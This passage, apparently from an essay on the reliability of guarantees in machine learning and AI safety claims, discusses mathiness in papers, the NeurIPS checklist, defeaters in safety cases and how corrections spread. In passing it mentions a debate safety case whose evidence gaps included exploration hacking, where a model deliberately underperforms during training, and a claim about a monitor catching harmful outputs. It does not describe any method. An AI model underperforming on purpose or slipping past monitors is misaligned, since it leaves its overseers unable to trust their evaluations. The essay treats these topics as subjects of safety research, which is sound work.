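| Security of the raw data | Who can alter the data, the labels or the learning rule |
| No equivalent | Why future data should resemble past data, and who checks |
| No equivalent | What harm the loss stands for |

The second row alone would improve many claims. If a filter is wrong on 1 percent of messages and its errors are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of making at least one mistake for a user who sends 100 messages. In the debate safety case, a limit on the average over all runs still allowed every action in one run to be bad.

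A standard for learning guarantees would be harder to write because of the differences in the last two rows. Differential privacy holds for every dataset, so nobody has to show that the data come from a fixed distribution, and its definition specifies the harm it limits. A claim about error needs evidence about both the data distribution and the harm, and the evidence about the data can go out of date. A counterpart to the guidelines would therefore need an expiry date or a monitoring requirement.

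It is too early to tell whether the guidelines changed anything. They do not bind vendors, so any change would have to come from buyers who ask for ε and the unit of privacy and refuse products that do not state them. Comparing vendors' sales material from before and after March 2025 would be a straightforward test.

### Mathematics that impresses

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, criticised a habit rather than a particular error. They use "mathiness" to mean mixing formal and informal claims so that readers cannot tell how the two are related. One form of it is the spurious theorem, which makes a paper look authoritative but does not support its main claims. They give the Adam paper as an example, and suggest that even a correct theorem about convex losses was perhaps unnecessary in an applied paper on training neural networks.

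Lipton and Steinhardt include themselves in the criticism. Steinhardt names a passage of his own that had little to do with the algorithm it accompanied, and Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him early in his PhD that a paper needed more equations to get past reviewers. If reviewers reward equations, asking authors to leave them out is unlikely to achieve much. They say the obvious remedy for each of these habits is "don't do it", and they present their thoughts on causes as speculation.

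In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a checklist on which authors report whether they have stated all the assumptions of their theorems and included complete proofs. They also report whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect what the paper contributes.

Kingma and Ba could have answered yes to every question on the checklist in good faith. They listed their assumptions, put what they believed was a complete proof in an appendix, and wrote in the abstract that the bound was for online convex optimisation. The checklist catches omissions, but not a wrong proof or a correct theorem that has little to do with the system in the experiments.

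There is little evidence of how the checklist has affected claims in papers. Researchers still publish papers with introductions that go beyond what the theorems prove, such as Liu, Li and Yang's 2026 paper on constrained learning. Li, Yi and colleagues did put their warning about safety-critical uses of RLHF theory in an impact statement, a section that some conferences now require, but they might have written the warning anyway. Measuring the checklist's average effect would require comparing abstracts with theorems in papers from before and after 2021, and nobody seems to have done this.

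### Objections inside the safety case

Safety engineers record doubts in a more demanding way, as defeaters. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning in a safety case. The developer writes it next to the part it applies to, and then either answers it or leaves it open. For example, if a company claims that its monitor catches 99 percent of harmful outputs, a defeater might be that the test outputs came from last year's model. The company can repeat the test with the current model, lower the claim, or leave the defeater open for the reviewer to see.

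The blank evidence boxes in Buhl and colleagues' debate safety case also make gaps in the evidence visible. Within about a year, Jang and colleagues had worked on exploration hacking, the subject of one box, and Li, Xun and colleagues had worked on the stability of arguments, the subject of the other. This fits the idea that visible gaps attract work, although both groups may have had other reasons to study these problems, and neither supplied all the missing evidence.

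The sketch also shows that a list of objections is limited to what its writers thought of and considered important. One of the sketch's authors later said that they had put too little emphasis on its weakest claim.

In a much worse example from aviation, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and that its writers had left many hazards open or unclassified. The people who accepted the case had not examined it closely enough. Open objections protect people only if a reviewer reads them and has the authority to ground the aircraft.

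In AI, the safety case format has so far helped researchers find problems to work on. The cases described here don't show whether it can stop a deployment, because the debate safety case is a sketch that no company has had to defend.

### Which corrections took hold

The most successful corrections started from a small case that anyone could check. Reddi and colleagues needed only three repeating losses. A large number falsely said to be prime illustrated the problem of obfuscated arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules of debate in response. The choice between Heaven and Hell illustrated the problem of permanent mistakes, which Plaut and colleagues addressed with bounds for agents that ask for help. Fluri and colleagues' error-regret mismatch also has simple examples, and Tang and colleagues' later bound accounts for the cause of the mismatch.

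In each of these cases, a researcher could also respond with a new theorem and publish it. Nobody gets a publication for correcting a lecture note or a database entry, which may be why the old claim about Adam still appears in them. General advice about good writing has the same disadvantage, since it doesn't identify a sentence that a particular person has to change.

Having somebody responsible for the text also helps corrections get taken up. Reddi and colleagues revised their proof in under two weeks, and the debate researchers made the people who found their error co-authors of the corrected paper. EASA commissioned the MLEAP study of its own guidance, so it has the evidence and the power to change the wording. If it takes up the correction, its final rules will require an informative number, not merely a quantifiable one.

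These examples overrepresent corrections that later work took up, because ignored corrections leave little trace. They also come mostly from researchers correcting one another. The buyers and regulators who rely on a safety claim rarely read revised preprints, so they would learn that a theorem had failed only if somebody told them. A safety case could address this with little effort by listing the theorems it depends on, with the version of each paper, and naming a person responsible for checking them for corrections.
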